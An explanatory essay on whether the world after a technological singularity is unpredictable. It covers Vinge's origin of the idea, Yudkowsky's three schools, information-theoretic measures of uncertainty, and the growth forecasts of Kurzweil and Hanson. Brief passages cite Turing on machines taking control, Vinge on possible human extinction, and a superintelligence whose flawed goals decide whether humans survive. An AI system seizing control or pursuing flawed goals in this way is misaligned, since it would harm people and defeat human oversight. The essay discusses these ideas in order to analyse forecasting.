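# Is the technological singularity unpredictable? What the claim means and whether it holds

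## Where the idea of an unforeseeable singularity came from

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a hypothetical transition in which minds more intelligent than any human come to drive technological change and so transform human affairs. Most people who use the term today are thinking of artificial intelligence, but it also covers humans who enhance their own brains, and networks of people and machines that become smarter than any of their members.

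A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which intelligent machines design even more intelligent ones, which then do the same. An explosion is probably the most discussed route to superintelligence, but superintelligence could also arrive slowly.

Writers on the subject often add that nobody can foresee what will follow the transition. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, defines the singularity as the point after which AI development is "out of human control and hard to predict", and credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first formulation, in 1965. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee" as one of the four parts of its definition. The credit to Good is only partly right, because he described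 the intelligence explosion, but the claim that its outcome is unforeseeable came mainly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who got it from a problem with writing stories.

### Before Vinge

People were extrapolating technological progress to infinity before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) begins with the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to thought itself, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, also made a fairly bold forecast, though of a different kind. In a passage that Transpolitica quotes, he wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines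 to take control at some stage.

The word "singularity" traces back to a conversation between John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary for a mathematical journal, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam paraphrases the conversation in a single sentence, in a passage about von Neumann's talk and character, and does not make clear which of them chose the word.

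The sentence is about what would happen to human affairs, not what anyone could know beforehand, and "life as we know it cannot go on" is itself a prediction. It does not mention intelligent machines either. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge took von Neumann to mean that progress would become so advanced that the situation "would be unknowable". This goes beyond Ulam's words, though the term "essential singularity" gives it some support. In complex analysis, as both mathematicians knew, the term means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so perhaps von Neumann meant something wilder than a steep curve. But Ulam gives no hint of this, and on the next page he describes von Neumann as a keen forecaster who projected history forward by "a sort of analytic continuation" (a method for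 extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined). By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but he was wrong to fear another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

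Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which was wrong. He also thought that it would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks like a very good guess now that all the leading AI systems use neural networks. He admitted ignorance only about the design principles of later machines. Ultraintelligent machines will design those, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" An engineer can similarly be confident that a future engine will be faster without being able to guess how it will work.

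### The wall across the future

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry. He wrote "hard" science fiction, which tries to extrapolate honestly from known science. The first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about a chimpanzee that a computer link had raised to human intelligence. The obvious sequel was a story about a human whose intelligence was raised the same way. Vinge once tried to write a story like that, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

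Vinge told this anecdote in a note to the story, and the web entry *Vinge law* reproduces the note. He wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He argued that someone as bright as Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and that a writer trying to imagine a superhuman mind is in the dog's position. Campbell's letter taught him to keep such characters offstage, in disguise, or in childhood. This is a demanding test of foresight, because a novelist needs scenes, motives and dialogue, while a forecaster might be satisfied with much less.

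Vinge came up with the name in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and two other science-fiction writers. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling the audience that earlier inventions had unexpected consequences that people could understand once they arrived, but that what came after superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". The comparison with a black hole probably occurred to him while he was speaking. He took credit only for the term, and said the idea that such a world would be beyond understanding was probably "lurking out there" already.

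Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in an opinion piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He opens by describing "a stone wall set across any clear view of our future", not very far down the road. He predicts that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own. History will then have reached "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the middle of a black hole, and "the world will pass far beyond our understanding".

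In the next sentences, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also prints, Vinge wrote that the singularity already "haunts" a number of science-fiction writers because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. Anyone who wants to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. So a good part of Vinge's evidence that the future beyond the singularity is unforeseeable was that science-fiction writers kept failing to extrapolate past it.

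Science fiction writers, including Vinge, found ways to write around a future they couldn't depict. In his *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend the crucial period in suspended time and return to find everyone else gone. His later space operas rely on what he called a magical assumption, that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, other authors have told the story through animals or through people whom the change has passed by.

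Vinge (1993) made the argument at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on March 30 and 31, 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

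In this paper, Vinge describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a ...". He again writes of a wall facing hard science-fiction writers, whose most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. They could once place that boundary millions of years ahead. Galactic empires had seemed to lie beyond it, but now, "sadly", even interplanetary ones did. Vinge had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

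Still, the paper predicts that progress will become much faster, that the triggering event may well surprise the researchers who cause it, and that automation will take over higher and higher-level jobs until there is true technological unemployment. It also predicts that no government will be able to stop any of this, since whoever abstains will lose out to a competitor. Most of these predictions concern the approach to the singularity, so they do not strictly conflict with the idea of a wall beyond which we cannot see. But Vinge also discussed what might come afterwards. He named human extinction as one possible outcome, considered how superhuman minds might treat or use minds of human level, and suggested that the "best guesses" about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about minds that are better than human ones and not merely faster. Making such guesses assumes that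 we can know something about that world. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly altered version of the paper, keeps that passage.

Vinge was more categorical in interviews. He told *Wired* in 1995 that the singularity got its name because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", according to a quotation in Elon University's database of predictions. In 2003 he told Jayme Blaschke, in the interview *Vernor Vinge*, that what follows the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to anyone living before it. This is the strong claim, that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after the singularity.

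### The 1998 exchange

Between those two interviews, Vinge defended the claim in public. The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that thousands of conversations about the singularity had covered too much to examine any part of it carefully. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and Vinge replied to the 13 who did. From September 6 to 20, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would greatly improve human life and abilities.

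Good, Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson were invited but sent no comments. The thirteen people who did comment included Hanson himself, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the science-fiction writers David Brin and Gregory Benford, and Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both later classified theories of the singularity.

The replies surprised Vinge, who was used to people doubting that a machine could ever match a human mind. The respondents mostly accepted that one could, and he observed that they most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He remained drawn to this strong claim but also offered a mild one, that the world after the singularity would only be harder to foresee or understand than earlier futures were.

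### What "singularity" means elsewhere

The exchange also led Vinge to explain his metaphor, which he had taken from two places.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere. The function 1/x has one at zero: it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and at zero it has no value. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how a model of self-improving AI can acquire a singularity of this type. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and let it grow at a rate that depends on its present level:

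dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a positive constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further growth. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and the curve becomes very steep but stays finite at every date. If r is greater than 1, the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. With r = 2, k = 1 and a starting level of 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). Capability reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and the formula is undefined at t = 1.

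Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must break down before that point, where something it left out takes over, and he suggests reading these growth curves in the same way. A function can also have a singularity without going to infinity. The absolute value of x is finite everywhere, but it has a singularity at zero, where its graph has a sharp corner and no definite slope.

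These mathematical examples don't involve ignorance. In the growth example, anyone can calculate the date of the singularity to any number of decimal places, and the absolute value function is as easy to follow on one side of its corner as on the other. Any suggestion that people cannot see past a singularity has to come from physics.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, also has singularities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes one as a breakdown in the geometry or some other basic structure of spacetime, and says this is hard to define precisely. The standard example is at the centre of a black hole. An essay from the Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that at such a singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down".

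An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light can escape. The known laws of physics fail at the singularity, but they hold at the horizon and in the region between the two, so physicists can calculate what happens to a traveller who crosses the horizon. However, an observer who stays outside can't receive any information from inside.

Vinge drew on both ideas, pointing to the centre of the black hole in 1983 and later to its horizon. In the Lightspeed interview he said the comparison had appealed to him because only "a few types of information" can come out of a black hole. That limit applies to outside observers, so it concerns the horizon. Taken literally, the comparison implies less ignorance than it seems to, because someone at a safe distance can still measure a black hole's mass, electric charge and spin.

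When the 1998 commentators pressed him, Vinge said he had wanted the idea of "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He did not think anything would become infinite, and he considered that implication the name's greatest weakness. He also accepted the phrase "prediction horizon", meaning the time beyond which a given observer's forecasts are no better than guesses. In the slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) made the same two points, that some regularity is lost and that what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable" than before.

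The failure of a simple model doesn't make prediction impossible. If trend lines for computer hardware stop being informative, some other way of reasoning may still work, and saying that a more complicated description is necessary suggests that one exists. To conclude that the future is "completely unknowable", Vinge needed the further premise that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own.

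Recent users of the event horizon metaphor have mostly dropped the idea that we can't know what lies beyond the horizon. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) quotes Elon Musk in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman four months later, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The paper interprets the horizon as a point of no return. Passing such a point would make the change irreversible, but not necessarily unpredictable.

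### Yudkowsky's three schools

Sandberg counted nine overlapping notions of the singularity in 2013, according to Fisher and Severini. Yudkowsky's shorter list is more useful here. Writing in 2007 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, he distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a stronger one.

- Accelerating Change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much more is coming. In the strong form, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and forecasters can say with fair precision when AI and other technologies will arrive. (Kurzweil's own date for the singularity is the mid-2040s.)
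- Event Horizon, which Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge. Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, until now the source of all progress, and the result will be stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form, one would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is "absolutely unpredictable".
- Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Minds that can improve minds close a loop, and each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next. In the strong form, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it runs into physical limits.

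The core claims support each other, but their strong forms contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person contradicts the strong Event Horizon view by making any prediction, and the strong Intelligence Explosion view by assuming that progress will continue at its old pace.

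The strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion views also conflict, although Yudkowsky does not spell this out. The claim that intelligence will rise until it reaches physical limits is a definite prediction about the world after the singularity, and nobody could justify it if that world were absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky belongs to one of the schools he describes, so he is not a neutral judge. But his summary of the Event Horizon view is close to what Vinge told interviewers in 1995 and 2003, and he is right that this was the original meaning of the term.

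## Not knowing the details and not knowing the broad outcome

The strong Event Horizon claim that Yudkowsky (2007) described, with its "absolutely unpredictable" future, leaves open what exactly nobody can predict. There are at least four candidates:

- When the singularity will come, if it comes at all.
- What the new minds will do, including what they will invent.
- What state the world will end up in, for example whether any humans are still alive.
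- What it would be like to live in that world.

People can estimate whether or when a singularity will happen while knowing very little about what would follow. Vinge gave dates for the singularity but only analogies for its aftermath. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, estimated the chance of a singularity within 100 years as a product, p(C) = p(C|B) p(B|A) p(A), where A is human-level AI, C is the singularity, and B is a step in between. Someone who gave each factor 50% would get 12.5%, but still wouldn't know what the world would look like the year after a singularity.

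Predicting actions is also different from predicting their results. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes how we can become less sure of an agent's exact actions but more sure of their outcome as the agent gets smarter. For example, a weak chess player expects to lose to a strong program but can't name the moves it will play. It is also possible to know the actions but not the result. A layperson could read every step of a chemical synthesis and have no idea whether the product is a medicine or a poison.

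In the 1998 exchange, Nick Bostrom pointed out that someone might know that superhuman minds had filled the universe with pleasure and still be unable to imagine how that pleasure felt. He accepted that posthumans' experience might be as incomprehensible to us as ours is to goldfish, but thought people could still predict much of posthumans' behaviour.

In this section, "specifics" means particular actions, inventions, dates and arrangements, and "broad character" means coarse features of the outcome, such as whether humans survive, who holds power and how fast the economy grows. When Vinge failed to write a story about a superhuman mind, he could not supply the specifics or the mind's inner life.

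### Unknown or unknowable

Bostrom complained that Vinge's claim implied that we cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity, which is a much stronger claim than that we don't know. He argued that anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't tell which present actions would help.

In his reply, Vinge made the mild claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The phrase "hard to predict" in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is just as mild. On the strong claim, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that human-level minds could understand higher ones in a general way. He also wrote that if the transition is slow, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death", which suggests he thought such speculation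 could get some things right.

Ignorance alone can't support the strong claim, however deep it is. The claim needs an argument that some limit stands in the way, and other fields do have arguments like that. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) sets out two of them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system of mechanical reasoning that can express arithmetic leaves some statements neither proved nor disproved, however much computing power it has. The other limit applies to unstable systems such as the weather, where small errors grow. In the standard case an initial error ε grows to εe^(λt) after time t, where λ measures how unstable the system is. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of δ therefore reaches a prediction horizon at

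T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only about 6.9/λ to T, so better instruments don't extend forecasts much. But T also depends on δ. If δ is as wide as the whole range in which the system moves, the error never exceeds it and there is no horizon. We can predict that January in Oslo will probably be colder than July, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year.

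A proof that something is unknowable has to specify what that thing is and how accurately it would have to be known. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers what he calls an impossibility result about predicting minds smarter than ours. He defines unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, even when its final goals are known, and he adds that better-than-random forecasts remain possible. So even if his proof works, it applies only to the details. Yampolskiy makes the result sound much stronger than it is by also calling unpredictability "Unknowability", a name for which he cites Vinge's 1993 paper.

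### Nielsen's test

Nielsen, who also took part in the 1998 exchange, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and asked what makes an event predictable. If it required certainty, hardly anything would qualify apart from things like tomorrow's sunrise. Nielsen suggested that we can predict an event if we do not assign equal probabilities to the different possibilities. For example, before the 1996 American presidential election nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would.

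On this account, a future is predictable to the extent that we can justify assigning unequal probabilities to the possibilities. The justification matters because anyone can make up unequal numbers. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say that people can't make useful predictions about a world that AI dominates, although he expected them to be much less reliable than before. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Nielsen proposed that people could at least "work on excluding some possibilities".

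Ruling out an outcome is a form of prediction, because it reduces that outcome's probability to zero and divides the probability it had among the remaining outcomes. A detective who clears three of ten suspects knows more than before, even without knowing who the murderer is.

### Measuring the two kinds of ignorance

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a formula in 1948 that makes it possible to measure this. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

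H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When H is calculated with base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy* (2024) reports that Shannon also called H "the uncertainty", and that von Neumann apparently persuaded him to call it entropy, after the similar formula in the physics of heat. H is zero when one outcome is certain. It is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, which is the case Nielsen would call unpredictable.

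Suppose that a forecaster can describe 1,024 detailed futures and has good reason to think them equally likely. Her uncertainty is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, the most that 1,024 possibilities allow. Now suppose that humans survive in 1,014 of these futures and die out in the other 10. The chance of survival is about 99%, and her uncertainty about survival is

−(1,014/1,024) log₂ (1,014/1,024) − (10/1,024) log₂ (10/1,024) ≈ 0.014 + 0.065 ≈ 0.08 bits

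If humans instead survive in 512 of the futures and die out in the other 512, her uncertainty about survival is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Her uncertainty about which detailed future will happen is 10 bits in both cases.

A second forecaster, who has ruled out all but two of the detailed futures, might be worse off. If the two are equally likely and humans survive in only one, he has just 1 bit of uncertainty, but all of it is about survival.

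| What the forecaster believes | Total uncertainty (bits) | About survival | About specifics, once survival is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 futures, split 1,014 to 10 | 10 | 0.08 | 9.92 |
| 1,024 futures, split 512 to 512 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 futures, split 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Not knowing the details therefore doesn't settle whether we can predict the broad outcome. We can't conclude that human survival is unpredictable just because we don't know what a superintelligence would do. It would be just as bad to argue that the broad outcome must be foreseeable because broad outcomes generally are. Grouping many detailed outcomes into a few classes and forecasting the class (coarse-graining) can never add uncertainty, but with two classes a forecaster might still consider both equally likely.

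The example also shows that the strong claim can't be expressed as equal probabilities for everything. If all 1,024 futures are equally likely and humans survive in 1,014 of them, then survival is far more likely than extinction. If survival and extinction are equally likely, then each of the 10 extinction futures must be, on average, about a hundred times as likely as each survival future. A consistent defender of the strong claim therefore has to say that no probabilities are justified at all. A statistician would naturally see this as quite different from assigning equal probabilities, which is a way of making a forecast.

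### Who chooses the classes?

The 99% in the example came from counting futures. A forecaster with no reason to think those futures equally likely could get almost any answer by writing a different list, and there is evidence that people do something like this.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, ran five studies of how people assign probabilities to a given list of events. People's answers were biased towards giving each listed event an equal probability. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller for people who knew more about the subject, though even top experts in decision analysis showed it. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of a world that nobody has experienced.

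The wording of a question can have the same effect without any list. There seem to be two possibilities if someone asks how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week, but seven if they ask how likely the hottest day is to be Sunday. In one of the original experiments, by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged the candidate's chance of success. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested more than two. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the results, but with weaker effects. They found no consistent effect on one of the judgment questions, or when people had to choose between bets.

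A survey that lists six kinds of AI catastrophe and one good outcome will probably get more pessimistic answers than one that only asks whether things will go well. Probabilities that come from a questionnaire's layout fail Nielsen's test, because nobody could justify them.

A forecaster can also make uncertainty look small by choosing lopsided classes. If one class contains just one of the 1,024 futures and the other contains the remaining 1,023, the uncertainty about the class falls to about 0.01 bits. The forecast that this one future won't happen is almost certain to be right, but it is useless. Entropy measures how unsure someone is about an answer, so low entropy doesn't show that the question was worth asking.

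Physicists have had this argument about entropy. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, objected to proofs of the second law of thermodynamics that relied on coarse-graining, because the entropy change they derived reflected only "the particular way in which we choose to coarse-grain". Grad (1961) was less concerned. He wrote that one object "may have many different entropies", each worthwhile, and that the right choice depends partly on the interests of the person studying it.

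Grad's attitude seems right for forecasts too. The classes depend on what people care about, but once someone has fixed them, which class the world falls into does not depend on the forecaster. It is reasonable to ask whether humans survive, even though a being with different concerns would group the futures differently. Forecasters shouldn't, however, pick the classes after seeing which ones give a confident answer.

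### When one detail decides the outcome

The physics of gases is the best-known success of coarse-graining. Nobody can track every molecule in a tank, but the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, describes the gas's large-scale properties very well, as *Prediction* (2010) explains. One mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, in a 25-litre tank at 300 kelvin has a pressure of about one atmosphere whatever the individual molecules are doing. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that even some processes with no shortcut for computing their details are predictable at a coarser level.

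The gas law works because no single molecule matters and the differences between molecules average out. That might not happen in a singularity. If one machine becomes far more powerful than everyone else and its goals contain one flaw, nothing would offset the flaw. The details and the broad outcome would still be different things, but not knowing one small detail would mean not knowing the broad outcome.

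Many systems can settle into any of several final states, like a ball that can come to rest in any of several valleys. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems call the set of starting points that lead to a given final state that state's basin of attraction. If the ball starts deep inside a basin, a forecaster can predict which valley it will end up in without knowing exactly where it started. Near the boundary between two basins, a tiny difference in the starting point can send the ball to a different valley.

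The shape of the boundary determines how much more accurate measurements help. Let f be the share of starting points whose final state is uncertain when the forecaster knows the starting point to within ε. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (2022) explains that f shrinks in proportion to ε when the boundary is smooth, so halving the error halves the uncertain share. With a fractal boundary, which is intricate at every scale, f shrinks only as ε^α, where α is less than 1. If α is 0.1, halving the error reduces the uncertain share by only 7%, and the forecaster needs measurements 1,024 times as accurate to halve that share. In the worst cases α is zero, and better measurements don't help.

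In *Basin entropy* (2016), Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues applied the entropy formula to these final states to measure how unpredictable they are, even when the system follows deterministic rules. Before that, according to *Unpredictability and basin entropy* (2022), researchers had names for many kinds of basin but could not measure which of two basins was more unpredictable. If the average entropy along a boundary is more than log 2 (one bit), the boundary must be fractal.

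Bostrom's 1998 picture of the future has a similar structure. He suggested that the world would probably settle into one of a fairly small number of end states, each determined by the values of whoever or whatever was in charge. He expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. If only serious mistakes can change the end state, most designs sit well inside a basin, and a forecaster can ignore most of the details. Forecasting is much harder if a trivial slip is enough. Nobody has mapped these basins or shown that a machine's goals behave like the starting point of a ball, so the mathematics shows only that both cases are possible.

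Even in the bad case, not every detail matters. Suppose that half of the 1,024 futures contain the flaw, and that humans die out in exactly those. One bit then decides the broad outcome, and the other nine are irrelevant to it. LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* argues that if we can predict what goals a superintelligence will have, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, by whatever method. This argument depends mostly on predicting the goals correctly, and a forecaster who gets them wrong will be confidently wrong about the result.

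Some broad features of the outcome might stay the same despite a mistake about goals. Arbital notes that we may be surer of an agent's means than of its ends, for instance when we recognize that an alien machine is harvesting energy but don't know what the energy is for. A flaw in the goals might then change whether humans survive but not how much energy the machine collects.

### Foreseeing an outcome without knowing whether it is good

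A correct forecast of the broad outcome can still leave out what people most want to know. Yampolskiy points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks the great majority of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Someone who correctly predicts that a machine will eliminate a disease doesn't know what else it will do along the way.

Survival is also a very wide class. Of the 1,014 futures in which humans survive, people today might welcome 507 and dread the other 507. The forecaster would then have 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether humans survive, and almost exactly 1 bit about whether the future is good. Someone deciding what to do now can use a forecast of the class best when the futures in it are about equally good. Narrower classes would help, but they are usually harder to forecast.

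Knowing more physical details about the future doesn't always tell us whether it will be good. Someone could know for certain that in a thousand years most of the matter in the solar system will be computers, and even know which programs they run, but she might not know whether those programs feel anything. If they do, the solar system could be full of happiness or misery. If they don't, there may be nobody there. Even if she learned that the programs were happy, she would have to decide whether a solar system of happy programs is better than one with a few billion humans, and people who agree on every fact about that future could disagree about this.

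## How unpredictability differs from disruption

Disruption, meaning the size of a change and how far it breaks existing arrangements, and uncertainty can each occur without the other. The world after the singularity would therefore not have to be unpredictable just because it was so unlike today's, though people often infer that it must be.

The reservoir behind China's Three Gorges Dam displaced more than a million people and flooded whole towns, and engineers knew years in advance how high the water would rise. The collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 was at least as disruptive, but hardly anyone predicted it, even among specialists on those countries. Small changes can also be foreseeable, like the clocks going forward, or unforeseeable, like the result of the coin toss at a football game.

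In a numerical forecast, the expected change and the margin of error are separate numbers. A forecaster might expect an economy to become 100 times larger, give or take 1%, or to stay the same size, give or take 50%. The first forecast involves far more disruption but far less uncertainty.

### Wood's bomb

The futurist David Wood includes both disruption and unpredictability in his definition of the singularity. In *The Singularity Principles*, a chapter of which appears on Transpolitica, he defines it as an unprecedented, radical discontinuity in human history, triggered by AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than humans. He says the change would take at most perhaps a decade and its outcomes would be practically impossible to foresee.

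Wood recognizes that calling the singularity unpredictable might seem to undermine his call for urgent action. He replies with the example of a terrorist who has connected a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, but the result will predictably be devastating. We can also be confident that people would discuss the attack in anguish on social media, but we can't be confident about what legislators would do.

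The example shows that someone can be sure of a change's size while being unsure of much else. But it fits Wood's own definition badly, because the bomb is unpredictable mainly in its timing. If the singularity were like the bomb, we would know its broad character and lack only the date and some specifics.

Wood borrows a better comparison from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. In an 1873 essay, Maxwell described a walker on a watershed between two valleys, in the same position as a ball near the boundary between two basins. The walker can be sure of a long descent but not of where it ends. Wood also cites David Brin, who thought the singularity could be wonderful or loathsome and that nobody could prove either outcome more likely. Either would be an enormous change, so Brin was uncertain about the direction of the change, not its size.

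Wood contrasts his definition with how Singularity University, an organisation that has taught courses on fast-improving technologies since 2008, uses the word. By his account, "singularity" there means little more than the disruption of an industry when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. These disruptions surprise people because exponential growth looks unimpressive at first. A camera sensor that starts at 0.01 megapixels and doubles every year needs almost seven years to reach one megapixel, but only a little over three more to reach ten. Someone who plotted the trend could have predicted this, so people are surprised because of their expectations and not because of any limit on what they could know.

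### Kurzweil's dates and Hanson's growth modes

Some people who forecast the most extreme disruption don't claim that it is unpredictable. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted technological change so fast and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life. According to LessWrong, he dates this change to 2045 by projecting trends in computing, gene sequencing and brain scanning.

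The usual hardware version of this argument starts with an estimate of the human brain's computing power and projects how much computing $1,000 will buy. If the trend continues, a $1,000 computer will match all human brains combined by around 2045. Wood has four objections: transistors are shrinking more slowly than they used to, software does not follow a simple exponential curve, one breakthrough can lead to much wider progress (as happened with neural networks around 2012), and all of this depends on a stable society. These are good reasons to distrust the date, but they don't show that dates are unknowable. Wood would prefer to give each date a probability, although he thinks even that is difficult.

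Robin Hanson's forecast is more startling. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he assembled 54 estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time he had to infer output from population, assuming that people lived close to subsistence. He found that three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fitted the data well. His 2008 article for a wider audience, *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, uses rounder numbers.

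| Growth mode | Doubling time, 1998 model | Doubling time, 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The two figures for industry differ because the 1998 model treats today's economy as a mixture of farming and industrial growth. The world economy currently doubles about every 15 years, but would double every 6.3 years if growth were entirely industrial.

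Hanson forecasts the next mode's doubling time by dividing the industrial doubling time by the size of earlier jumps. In the 2008 article, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. Dividing 15 years by these numbers gives about three weeks and three months. Hanson's published range of a week to a month seems to be based on the 6.3-year figure instead. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

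Hanson dated the next transition by counting how many times the economy doubled in each mode of growth. It doubled about nine times under hunting and seven under farming. It had already doubled ten times under industry, so on that pattern a new mode was overdue. If industry instead lasts 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the next mode would arrive around 2075.

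The cause he had in mind was a machine that could replace human labour. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such a machine would affect nearly everything, whereas an improvement to one small sector could not. Companies could copy these machines far faster than parents can raise and educate workers. The machines would not need to be smarter than people to have this effect.

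To test this forecast, Hanson gave his models only the data up to 1900. One of them implied that the economy would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The model he preferred gave only 22-fold growth. It got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right but put the date when industry became dominant at around 2060 instead of 2020, and Hanson concluded that his timing estimates were less reliable than his growth rates. The test is limited because the Industrial Revolution was already in the data by 1900, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted a new growth mode before it began. Hanson describes the earlier transitions as "seemingly unheralded".

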